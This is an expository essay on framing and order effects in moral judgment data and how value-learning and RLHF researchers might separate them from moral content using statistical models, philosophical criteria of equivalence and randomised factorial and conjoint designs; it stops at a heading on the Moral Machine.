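# Treating framing and order as nuisance variables when learning moral values from judgments

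## Moral verdicts, framings and what a nuisance variable is

Value learning means trying to infer what people consider right or valuable from their judgments or choices, usually to guide an AI system. The data are verdicts, which are recorded answers to moral questions about cases, such as "permissible", a 6 on a seven-point scale of badness, or a choice of one patient over another. Researchers use verdicts because nobody has a formal statement of ethics that a programmer could implement, but almost anyone can answer a question about a case.

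People and language models often change their moral verdict on the same case when someone rewords the question or moves it to another place in a series. Experimenters call an unwanted influence like this a nuisance variable. Their standard treatment is to vary it on purpose, estimate its effect, and remove that effect from the results. Applying this treatment to moral judgments assumes that the experimenter can tell the presentation of a case from its substance, and that something remains once the effect of presentation is removed.

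### Learning a decision rule from verdicts

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that uses people's moral judgments to make decisions for self-driving cars. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident. Each outcome is a list of features, such as the number of victims and their age, health and species. The researchers fit a model to each voter's choices that scores every possible outcome, including those the voter never saw, then merged the individual models into one summary. When the car meets a new dilemma, the system uses the summary to predict how the voters would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under two standard models of choice, the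 option with the highest typical score is an acceptable winner by most familiar voting rules. The system can therefore decide by comparing scores, so anything that distorts the scores can change the decision.

The fitting step is easier to see in a smaller study. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features describe each patient, among them years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. One of their models gives each feature F a weight β and sets

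ln [ P(choose A) / P(choose B) ] = sum over features of β_F × (A_F − B_F)

The left side is the log odds of choosing patient A. The right side is the sum of the differences between the patients on each feature, each multiplied by that feature's weight. The weights represent what the system has learned about the person's values. For instance, a weight of 0.3 on dependent children would mean that each extra child multiplies the odds of choosing that patient by about 1.35.

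*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists work of the same general design on food banks, kidney allocation and the answers of language models. In the standard version, the learner (the program that fits the model) looks for the model that best reproduces people's responses, including any effects of how the questions were presented. Suppose a kidney survey has "this patient will be saved" beside the younger patient and "this patient will otherwise die" beside the older one, and the first phrase attracts more choices. People will then pick the younger patient more often than their view of age warrants, and the fitted weight on age will include the excess. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this bias. The system will then apply that weight to patients who haven't been described in either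 way.

The same worry applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models may learn framing effects instead of coherent values. In their example, a rater picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts. The rater may have a real but weak preference, which would be defensible to train on, or may be responding to surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn. The usual choice models do not distinguish between these cases. The practical effect is harder to estimate. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their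 data, the majority's view of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, but framing is only one of many causes of inconsistency.

### Framings and order effects

A framing is any way of presenting a case that is assumed to leave its moral content unchanged. Moral content means the features of the case that bear on what someone ought to do. Framings include the wording, the choice of narrator and the format of the answer. Raising the number of workers in danger from 5 to 15 is not a framing, because it changes the facts. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) excluded manipulations of that sort when it pooled 146 experiments, and found a small to moderate average effect.

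The classic example of a framing effect uses the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants dilemmas in a "kill" wording and the other half the same dilemmas in a "save" wording. The wording strongly influenced the answers, even though the outcomes were identical. People agreed more readily with switching the trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one, according to Demaree-Cotton (2016) in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

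The survey *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reproduces a pair of such wordings from an earlier study by Petrinovich, published in 1993. In the killing version, throwing the switch results in the death of the one person on the side track, and doing nothing results in the death of the five. In the saving version, throwing the switch results in the five being saved, and doing nothing results in the one being saved. Each version states half of what will happen and leaves the reader to supply the other half. (What it takes for two descriptions to count as the same case is a harder question than this example suggests.)

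The adjective people are given to judge an act affects their verdict. *Wording effects in moral judgments* describes an experiment in which people judged 15 vignettes using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

An order effect is a change in the verdict on a case caused by the cases or questions that came before it. The usual example uses the switch case and the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, tabulated by Demaree-Cotton, two groups read the same text of the switch case. Turning the trolley was acceptable to 94% of the people who judged the switch case first, compared with 78% of those who had just judged the footbridge case.

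Demaree-Cotton counts order effects as a kind of framing effect and notes that psychologists often reserve the term "framing effect" for wording. Keeping the two apart is convenient, because a framing is part of the case as the person sees it, while an order effect depends on what the person judged beforehand. The position of two options within a single question then counts as framing. It needs particular attention in language models, which are known to favour an option for its position. For this reason, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented each pair of situations in both orders when asking models to indicate with a single number which was morally worse.

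### Nuisance variables

A nuisance variable is something that affects the data but is not what one wants to learn. Suppose a clinic weighs its patients with their clothes on. The scale is accurate, but the clothes add a kilogram or two. If the clinic wants to know whether its patients gained weight over the winter, the clothes are a nuisance variable. Because people wear more in winter, the clinic might conclude that everyone has gained a kilogram when they are only wearing heavier clothes.

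A clinic that weighs clothed patients can control the clothing by giving everyone the same gown, or model it by recording what each patient wore and subtracting an estimate of its weight. Both methods work because the clinic can tell bodies from clothing without relying on the scale readings. A tailor comparing winter coats could use the same readings and treat the patients' bodies as the nuisance. Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the question, and someone has to decide that before the statistical analysis begins.

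Judgments can also serve as measurements, and they too have nuisance variables. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* give the example of judging whether an object is near or far. The answer shifts if another person in the scene can interact with the object, although that person doesn't affect the distance. Distance can be checked with a tape measure, but there is no agreed instrument for checking moral judgments, so a researcher who calls wording a nuisance relies on an argument that wording is morally irrelevant.

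### A simple model of a verdict

With that argument granted, the simplest model of a verdict is a sum:

verdict = moral content of the case + framing + order + person + interactions + noise

In symbols, for person p judging case c in framing f and order o:

Y = m + C(c) + F(f) + O(o) + P(p) + I + e

Here m is the overall average. C(c) is how much the case's moral content raises or lowers the verdict, which is what value learning aims to estimate. F(f) is the shift due to the framing, O(o) the shift due to the order, and P(p) the person's general leniency or severity. I is the sum of the interactions, which are effects of a combination beyond the separate effects of its parts, such as when a wording matters in one case but not in another. The noise term, e, is the variation in a person's answers to the same question that the model does not explain. For ratings, Y can be the rating itself.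 For yes-or-no verdicts, the sum usually gives the log odds of a "yes", because the sum can take any value but a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits a model of nearly this form to human answers. It gives each participant and each scenario its own baseline and adds a coefficient for each of three types of variation in the scenario (emotional, relational and consequentialist). The baselines varied more across scenarios (estimated spread 1.25) than across participants (0.55), and all three types of variation moved people towards the rule-breaking action. But a relational variation may well add a morally relevant fact about who is related to whom. A good fit does not show whether a term stands for a nuisance or for moral content, because the equation has the same form in both cases.

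The noise term also deserves some suspicion, because it absorbs every effect that the model has no separate term for. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney comparisons within and across sessions and found that people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. They also reshuffled the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients at each showing. This was sensible because it stops people recognising the question, but it means that the 6–20% includes any effect of layout.

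How hard it is to remove a framing effect depends mostly on the interactions. Suppose first that there are none. If every case in a study uses the saving wording, each verdict contains the same F, which cancels when two cases are compared, just as identical gowns do not affect which patient is heavier. If the wording varies between cases, the researcher can estimate the difference between the two wordings on a few cases and subtract it from the rest, including cases not yet written.

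Real order effects can differ in size and direction from case to case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, had philosophers and other academics rate trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a full point worse. The pushing case averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, which is slightly better. The gap between the cases was therefore 2.3 points when each came first, but only 1.0 when each came second.

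A researcher who assumed one common order effect would average the two shifts, get +0.35, and subtract that from both later ratings, which would leave the gap at 1.0. Correcting this requires estimating a separate shift for each case, and so showing every case in both positions. Even then, the researcher could not predict the shift for a new case from these estimates without some further theory. This is a serious limitation because value learning is largely about new cases. Petrinovich and O'Neill likewise found that order affected the answers to one series of dilemmas but had no major effect on two others.

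Some apparent interaction comes from the choice of scale. Suppose a change of wording lowers approval of one act from 70% to 35%, which divides the odds by about 4.3. Dividing the odds by the same amount would lower approval of another act from 95% to 81%. The effect is the same in log odds, but approval drops by 35 points in the first case and 14 in the second. But scale does not fully explain the results of the 2008 experiment with the switch and footbridge cases. Approval of switching moved by 16 points near the top of the scale, where movement is hardest, while approval of pushing stayed near the middle, at 46% and 48%.

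Even when a framing effect is constant across cases, the data determine only the difference between two framings, not where zero lies. Statisticians commonly make the framing terms add up to zero, which defines the content of a case as its average over the framings in the study. This convention doesn't affect how cases are ranked, but it can determine whether an act counts as permissible.

### An invented example

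In a hypothetical survey about an act that saves five people and kills one, a random half of the respondents read that the act saves five, and 70% of them approve. The other half read that it kills one, and 35% approve. The majority verdict flips, meaning that it changes sides when only the framing changes. A learner that pooled the answers without tracking which framing each respondent read would record 52.5% approval, the same as it would for an act that divides people almost evenly under any description.

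Someone who wants to learn a value from this survey can respond in several ways:

- Average over the framings. Equal weights give 52.5%, a narrow majority in favour; counting the killing description twice gives about 47%, a narrow majority against.
- Choose one framing as the authoritative one and accept its figure, 70% or 35%.
- Keep only what agrees. Across cases, this means discarding the act and retaining those on which both descriptions produce the same majority. Across people, it means showing everyone both descriptions and retaining those who answer alike, which this survey cannot do because each respondent saw only one.
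- Abstain, so that the system records no verdict on the act and leaves the decision to someone else. Flanigan and Si study a related option in which the respondents do the abstaining: a person who feels torn between two answers can report that and does not have to pick one.

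## When two descriptions present the same moral case

Anyone who treats "saves five" and "kills one" in the invented survey as two framings of one case assumes that they have the same moral content. The gap between 70% and 35% approval can't confirm this, because two different cases could also produce it. The assumption needs other support, and the standards researchers use to judge whether two cases are the same sometimes conflict.

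### Four standards of sameness

By the loosest standard, two descriptions present the same case if they describe the same outcomes. The switch and footbridge trolley cases then count as one, since both end with one person dead and five alive. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can accept this, but under many moral theories, turning a trolley is morally different from using a man's body to stop it.

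Logical equivalence is stricter, since each description must be true whenever the other is. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give the example of a medical treatment with "a 20% mortality rate within 5 years" or "an 80% survival rate after 5 years". In the more famous Asian disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and officials can choose a safe programme or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the safe programme when they read that "200 people will be saved", and the gamble when they read that "400 people will die". But these sentences are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200, and a reader who takes it to mean at least 200 is considering a better programme.

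A third standard is information equivalence, which Sher and McKenzie (2006) define in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two wordings meet it when a reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

Finally, two descriptions can match in their moral reasons, meaning that the same considerations count for and against the act, with the same weight. This standard isn't simply stricter than the others, because descriptions that state different facts can still meet it. For example, changing the trolley from red to blue doesn't change the reasons for and against diverting it.

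| Pair of descriptions | Same outcomes | Logically equivalent | Same information | Same moral reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% survive / 20% die | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Red trolley / blue trolley | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diverting a trolley onto one person / pushing one person in front of it | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| 5 workers in danger / 15 workers in danger | No | No | No | No |

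The definition of a framing relies on the last standard, which nobody can check by comparing sentences. In practice, researchers check whether the two descriptions match in outcomes or logic and assume that they also meet the last standard.

### What a choice of words can reveal

Sher and McKenzie argue that if speakers use wording A more often when some background fact holds than when it doesn't, then hearing A is evidence that the fact holds. For instance, people tend to describe a proportion by whichever part is larger than they expected. In one experiment they describe, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. When black came up three times, 83% reported the number of black outcomes if only one side of the die was black, compared with 36% if five sides were. Listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, and had to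 pour water from one to the other and then hand over a cup. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" chose the glass that had started full more often than those asked for "a half-full cup". So a patient who hears about a treatment's mortality rate has some reason to suspect that the rate is unusually high.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same explanation for why people rate beef higher when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". On this explanation, the first label suggests that beef is typically less than 75% lean. It is open to dispute whether people infer this from the speaker's behaviour or whether it is part of what the label means, as Fisher (2020) discusses in *Meaning and framing*. If it is part of the meaning, such pairs of descriptions were never fully equivalent.

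The evidence is weaker for choices like the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a complete description of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the safe programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, as did 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who initially thought the speaker equally likely to prefer either programme should therefore put the probability that the speaker prefers the safe one at about 63% on hearing it described with "saved" (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48)), and at about 27% on hearing "die". The wording does leak information about the speaker's preference, but participants mostly described the gamble using both terms, which the standard versions of the problem do not do. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage matters much in those versions.

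For value learning, I'd separate what a wording implies about the facts from what it implies about the writer's opinion. If readers of one wording infer that the victim is a child, they have judged a different case, and the researcher should state the victim's age in both versions. If they infer from "kills one" that the writer disapproves, and defer to the writer a little, that is reasonable too. But a randomised survey picks the wording by chance, so the wording isn't evidence of anyone's opinion, and the learner should remove the resulting shift in judgments.

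### The argument for discarding the difference

The usual case for treating a framing effect as a fault runs as follows:

1. The two descriptions are equivalent.
2. Equivalent cases deserve the same verdict.
3. So if the verdicts differ, at least one of them contains an error.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "equivalent" means. If it means having the same outcomes, the premise is a controversial moral theory. If it means logically equivalent, Sher and McKenzie reject the corresponding principle for decisions, because a reader also learns something from the choice of words. If it means having the same moral reasons, the premise is close to a truism, since nothing is left that could justify a different verdict. An argument can therefore go wrong by showing that two descriptions are equivalent in logic or outcomes, then treating them as if they had been shown to involve the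 same moral reasons.

The philosopher John Broome discusses a similar problem about consistency in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences look circular, but Maurice replies that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so it is a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is Rome. If people could split outcomes like this whenever they liked, nobody's preferences would ever count as inconsistent. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other.

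By this rule, "saves five" and "kills one" present different cases only if something besides the verb justifies approving of one more than the other. The drawback is that somebody has to make a moral judgment before the learning starts, though a smaller one than the learner is meant to acquire. For example, a person can be sure that the colour of a trolley is irrelevant without knowing how to weigh one life against five.

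José Luis Bermúdez, in *Rational framing effects* (2022), argues that people can reasonably prefer an act under one description and not under another, even when they know that both describe the same act. His example is Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, and prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, while knowing that taking the throne is murdering the king. Each description brings out a real consideration. One reply is that Macbeth should weigh both considerations together and reach one verdict, and that until he does, he is undecided and does not yet have two rational preferences. Bermúdez thinks that in hard cases there may be no neutral description under which to weigh them. Even if he is right, his argument covers only descriptions that bring out different reasons, so it does not justify reversals of judgment caused by a change of font.

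This conclusion doesn't identify which verdict is wrong, so it doesn't justify averaging them. One verdict may also be better informed than the other. *Framing Effects* points out that judging one trolley case first may draw attention to a feature of the next case's causal structure, in which case the contrast has revealed a morally relevant difference. The same notes quote Kahneman's more radical suggestion that our moral intuitions "are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, there may be no underlying verdict that would make either answer wrong.

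### Whether "saved" and "die" describe different acts

Some philosophers, including Tamara Horowitz in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), have argued that the disease problem and the distinction between harming and not aiding have a common explanation. Horowitz used two examples from the philosopher Warren Quinn. In one, a driver can reach five people in danger only by leaving another person unaided. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Most people object to the second rescue but not the first, and Quinn took this as support for a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

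Horowitz offered an explanation based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, in which people measure outcomes from a baseline and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The person on the road will live if the driver stays away, so people see his death as a loss. The person the driver leaves behind is already in danger, so people see his death as a missed gain. If this fully explains the intuition, it has the same source as the disease reversal, and a learner that corrects for one should arguably correct for the other.

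Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, disputed this use of psychology. The distinction between losing something and not gaining it differs from the distinction between harming and not aiding. A drowning swimmer loses his life, but a bystander who throws no rope fails to aid him without harming him. In the disease problem, the disease causes the deaths under either wording, so "400 people will die" does not imply that the officials kill anyone. Mark van Roojen replied differently in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), arguing that Horowitz overlooks the role of reflection on our first intuitions. On his view, a psychological explanation of an intuition does not by itself remove the support that the intuition gives to a principle.

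In *Doing, allowing, gains, and losses*, Colombo proposes the reverse of Horowitz's explanation. The change of baseline may lead people to classify the same programme as doing harm under one wording and allowing harm under the other, and they may take more risks to avoid causing deaths than to prevent them. People would then be applying a distinction that many of them endorse, but inconsistently, since the programme itself has not changed. If Colombo is right, a learner should correct for the effect of "die" in the disease problem but keep the distinction for cases in which one person kills and another fails to rescue. If Horowitz is right, the learner has much less reason to keep it. The reversal in people's choices is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

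### Two explanations of the same numbers

The invented survey raises the same problem in a form that is easy to write down. In log odds, 70% approval is +0.85 and 35% is −0.62, so the gap between the descriptions is 1.47. Let D be the part of the gap that reflects a moral difference between the cases, and B the part that wording alone produces. The data give one equation:

D + B = 1.47

Any values of D and B that add up to 1.47 fit the data equally well. If D = 0 and B = 1.47, people have one stance and a wording bias. If D = 1.47 and B = 0, they are judging two morally different cases without bias. Other possibilities include D = 0.70 and B = 0.77, and D = −1 and B = 2.47, in which case the killing description deserves more approval but the wording bias hides this. A million more respondents would make the estimate of the total very precise but would not show how to divide it between D and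 B.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), which gives the person's action in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the observer is already assumed to know the whole policy.

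The simplest explanation of people's judgments is not necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward together, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the survey, one such explanation is that respondents value nothing and merely produce answers. Another is that they are perfectly rational and value exactly what they say under each wording, which makes every framing effect a moral difference. A third is that they are perfectly anti-rational and always approve of what they think is wrong. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with informal arguments, and the result also assumes a reasonable programming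 language. But they proved that reversing both the planner and the reward changes the length very little, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that observation cannot supply. For the survey, assuming that the two descriptions give the same moral reasons would settle the split, because it sets D to 0 and assigns the whole 1.47 to wording. One could also estimate B less directly, from other pairs of descriptions whose equivalence nobody doubts. That requires assuming D = 0 for those pairs. It also requires assuming that the wording effect is the same size from case to case, which is often false.

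Examining the decision-maker's internal procedure could help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and be relying on how confident he looks. The two decision procedures differ even though they lead to the same action. Even with access to the procedure, the observer has to assume that its parts mean what they appear to mean.

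### Ways to draw the line

The simplest method is for an expert to stipulate which differences are irrelevant. This takes little effort and makes the assumption explicit, but experts disagree about the differences that matter most. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Kahneman says he finds it hard to believe that the switch and footbridge cases differ in morally relevant ways. Voorhoeve proposes that they do, because pushing the man uses him as a means. Kahneman still finds pushing him deeply repugnant and declines to give up that verdict, so stipulating that the cases are equivalent would not settle how to treat even his own judgments.

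Another method is to ask respondents which differences matter. This works well in an example from Kahneman. People decided on compensation for a man shot during a robbery, either in his regular shop or in one he was visiting only because his regular shop was closed. The median award differed by $100,000, but people did not think the choice of shop justified a larger award, so they would class that difference between the cases as a nuisance.

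Judgments about moral relevance can also depend on framing. In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, Andow (2017) asked people whether particular facts counted for or against an act. In the disease problem, 92% agreed that 400 people "dying" counted against the safe programme, compared with 74% for 400 people "not being saved". In one of the trolley experiments, 93% of people who judged the diverting case first agreed that preventing five deaths was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley, compared with 75% of those who had just judged the pushing case. Andow regards most of the effects as small, though, and puts the burden of proof on those who think that judgments of relevance are badly unstable. He was more surprised by the level of disagreement, which ranged from about 6% to 40% on statements that some philosophers consider self-evident.

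Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many respondents had misread these questions as asking what the person should do. He repeated two experiments with both the original wording and a revised version. The revised version first asked what the person should do, then explained that each consideration was to be judged on its own, and offered only "agree" or "disagree" as answers. Agreement was higher with the revised version, rising from 70% to 90% in one experiment and from 66% to 87% in the other. The order effect also disappeared. With the original wording, 91% agreed that saving five counted in favour of diverting the trolley when that case came first, and 62% when it came second. With the revised version, the figures were 95% and 93%.

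This is good evidence that part of the instability came from the question. But Dabbagh changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The revised statements also called each death "a negative aspect" of the act before asking whether the death counted against the act, and he acknowledges that people may have been agreeing with that description. More importantly for value learning, both studies tested whether people think a death counts, not whether they think a difference between two descriptions counts. People can agree on every reason and still weigh the reasons differently when the wording changes.

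A researcher could also have a separate group read both descriptions side by side, without knowing the verdicts, and say whether anything that matters has changed. This stops the researcher from deciding that a difference is only framing after seeing that it had an effect that looks embarrassing. These raters would probably miss information that only one wording implies, though, because someone who reads both versions can use each to fill gaps in the other. To catch this, the researcher could ask people who read only one version what they assumed about the victim, the risks and who is to blame.

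Three common variations give these methods different amounts of trouble:

- **Act and omission.** Expert stipulation fails here, because the experts are divided. Cushman and Young (2011) hypothesise that the distinction affects moral judgment through people's views about what caused the harm and what the person intended. If so, respondents see different facts in the two versions, and raters would be likely to notice. The safer course is to record the difference as part of the case and estimate its weight. An overseer can set that weight to zero later, but a model that has learned to ignore the difference may be unable to recover it.
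- **A named victim.** Most people would probably agree that a name is no reason to save someone. But replacing "a patient" with "Rosa" suggests a sex and perhaps an ethnicity or an age, so the versions can differ in information even if everyone agrees about the reasons. Naming everyone in the case and randomising the names removes much of the problem. Explicit identities are harder. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, varied the attributes of the people in 16 trolley prompts for a small language model, which stated lower confidence on several of them. Whether that is a fault depends on which attributes are incidental, and someone has to decide this before testing the model.
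- **First- and third-person telling.** Andow replaced "Abigail" with "you" in two experiments and found no effect on judgments of relevance, and Dabbagh found none in eight comparisons. Yet Andow cites earlier work in which people rated diverting the trolley as less permissible when they were the ones doing it. Stable reasons with shifting verdicts are what one would expect from a nuisance variable, so this variation has the best claim of the three to be a framing. The claim is still provisional, since a failure to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none, and neither study asked whether being the one who acts is itself a reason.

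## Separating moral factors from wording by randomised design

Once a researcher has decided which differences between descriptions count as moral and which as framing, an experiment can measure their effects separately by randomising each independently, so that neither tends to accompany the other. In a factorial vignette study, people read and judge a short story whose details the experimenter varies. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles shown side by side, each a list of attributes with randomly drawn values. The kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues uses this second design.

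### A small crossed design

A researcher who wants to know how the number of lives saved and the means of harm affect moral verdicts could proceed as follows:

1. List the moral factors and their levels. Here the act saves either 2 or 10 people, and the agent either diverts a trolley onto a man or pushes him into its path.
2. List the framings. Every story states all the deaths and rescues, but the final question asks about an act that would "save" the group or one that would "kill" the man. The answer "permissible" comes either first or second.
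3. Write a text for every combination, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions.
4. For each respondent, toss a separate coin for each of the four variables.
5. Compare the average verdicts at the different levels of each variable.

Suppose the approval rates, averaged over the position of the answer, are these invented figures:

| Case | "Save" question | "Kill" question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverting, 2 saved | 70% | 50% |
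| Diverting, 10 saved | 80% | 60% |
| Pushing, 2 saved | 40% | 36% |
| Pushing, 10 saved | 50% | 46% |

The researcher estimates the effect of the means of harm by subtracting the average of the four pushing cells (43%) from the average of the four diverting cells (65%), which gives 22 points. Both averages contain the same mix of wordings and numbers of people saved, so the effects of those variables cancel. The same procedure gives 10 points for saving ten people instead of two (59% against 49%) and 12 points for the "save" question (60% against 48%). If putting "permissible" first adds 4 points to every version, that effect cancels too, because about half the respondents in each cell see it first.

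The interaction between wording and means is a difference of differences. The "save" question raises approval of diverting by 20 points but approval of pushing by only 4, so the interaction is 16 points. Equivalently, approval of diverting exceeds approval of pushing by 30 points under the "save" wording and by 14 under the other. The 22 points are the average of these two gaps.

Interactions take more data to estimate than main effects do. With 1,600 respondents judging one story each, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 2.5 points for a main effect and 5 for the interaction. An interaction of 8 points could easily go undetected, even though it is large enough to make subtracting the same wording effect from every case unreliable.

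### When each factor has its own phrasing

Now suppose the researcher writes only one text for each means of harm, and asks about "saving" in the diverting story and "killing" in the pushing story. The comparison is then 75% against 41%, so the means of harm appears to make a 34-point difference. If the wordings were swapped, the comparison would be 55% against 45%, a 10-point difference, even though the respondents' views are the same in both studies. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of wording from the effect of the means in either study, because the two always change together.

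Studies that reuse existing stories can have this problem. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral stories from four papers and had experts label each one for factors such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect and whether it was avoidable. They then estimated how much each factor influenced the judgments of people and language models. The original researchers had often changed only a few words between versions of a story, but stories from different papers also differ in setting and style, and 62 is too few to be confident that these differences average out.

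Sometimes moral factors and wording can't be fully crossed, since nobody can describe a push without a word for pushing. The researcher can still write several phrasings for each level of a moral factor (such as "pushes", "shoves" and "knocks" for pushing) and draw one at random. If the gap in judgments between diverting and pushing is large compared with the spread among phrasings, the choice of verb probably doesn't explain it.

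### The average marginal component effect

The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. It is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes level. In a simplified form of the notation that Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) use in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*,

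AMCE = average over a of [ Y(new level, a) − Y(old level, a) ]

a stands for all the other attributes of the profile, and Y is the share of people who would choose a profile with that level and those attributes over a randomly drawn competitor. The AMCE averages over the distribution from which the experimenter draws a, so a different mix of profiles can give a different AMCE. The estimate is just the share of profiles with the new level that people chose, minus the share of profiles with the old level that they chose. The 22 points above are an AMCE with approval in place of choice.

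The subtraction works under three main assumptions: the experimenter randomised the attributes, a person's choice does not depend on the pairs they saw earlier (no carryover), and people would choose the same profile if the left and right columns traded places (no profile-order effect).

In a study of framing, it is better to estimate the effect of position than to assume it has none. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) suggest doing this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* by recording position as one more attribute. Wording can be handled the same way, and this matters more, because a conjoint table that gives each level a single fixed phrase confounds the level with its wording, as described above.

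*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) offers formal tests of both assumptions. Its carryover test checks whether the attributes in one pair alter the weight people give to attributes in the next. For example, someone who feels they relied too heavily on profession in one pair may rely more on country of origin in the next. Passing the test is some evidence against carryover but doesn't rule it out, particularly in a small sample.

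### What the average can hide

An attribute can affect judgments even if its AMCE is zero, because opposite effects cancel in the average. For example, if the "save" question raised approval of diverting by 12 points and lowered approval of pushing by 12, its AMCE would be zero. Effects can also cancel across people.

Ham and colleagues show that this happens in practice by reanalysing an earlier experiment on immigration, in which the AMCEs showed little difference between applicants from Mexico and from Europe. They tested whether the country made any difference, in any combination with other attributes or with the respondent's own characteristics. Their method redraws the attribute many times using the experiment's own randomisation, then checks whether a flexible model detects a stronger pattern in the real data than in the redrawn data. The pattern was stronger in the real data, so at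 least some respondents treated Mexican and European applicants differently. They found a similar result for the gender of candidates for Congress, where the original AMCE had also been close to zero.

The AMCE can also have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Suppose that pairs of patients vary only in age (young or old) and waiting time (long or short), each drawn by coin toss. Sixty percent of respondents choose whoever has waited longer and use youth as a tie-breaker. The other 40% always choose the older patient if the ages differ. In the first group, being young raises a patient's chance of selection by 25 points, since age matters only when the waiting times are equal. In the second group, it lowers the chance by 50 points. The AMCE of youth is therefore 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points, although 60% of people prefer the younger patient when all else is equal. Unlike a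 majority vote, the AMCE depends on how strongly an attribute affects each person's choices, so a learner would be wrong to infer from a negative AMCE of youth that most people favour older patients.

The list of attributes can act as a framing. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that people attend to whatever a table displays, which inflates the effects of those attributes compared with real decisions, where people also attend to many other things. They expect an attribute's effect to shrink or even reverse as the table grows longer, and report support for this from existing experiments and their own. To detect such an effect, a researcher would have to randomise which attributes appear, because randomising values within a fixed table can't reveal it.

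### The Moral Machine

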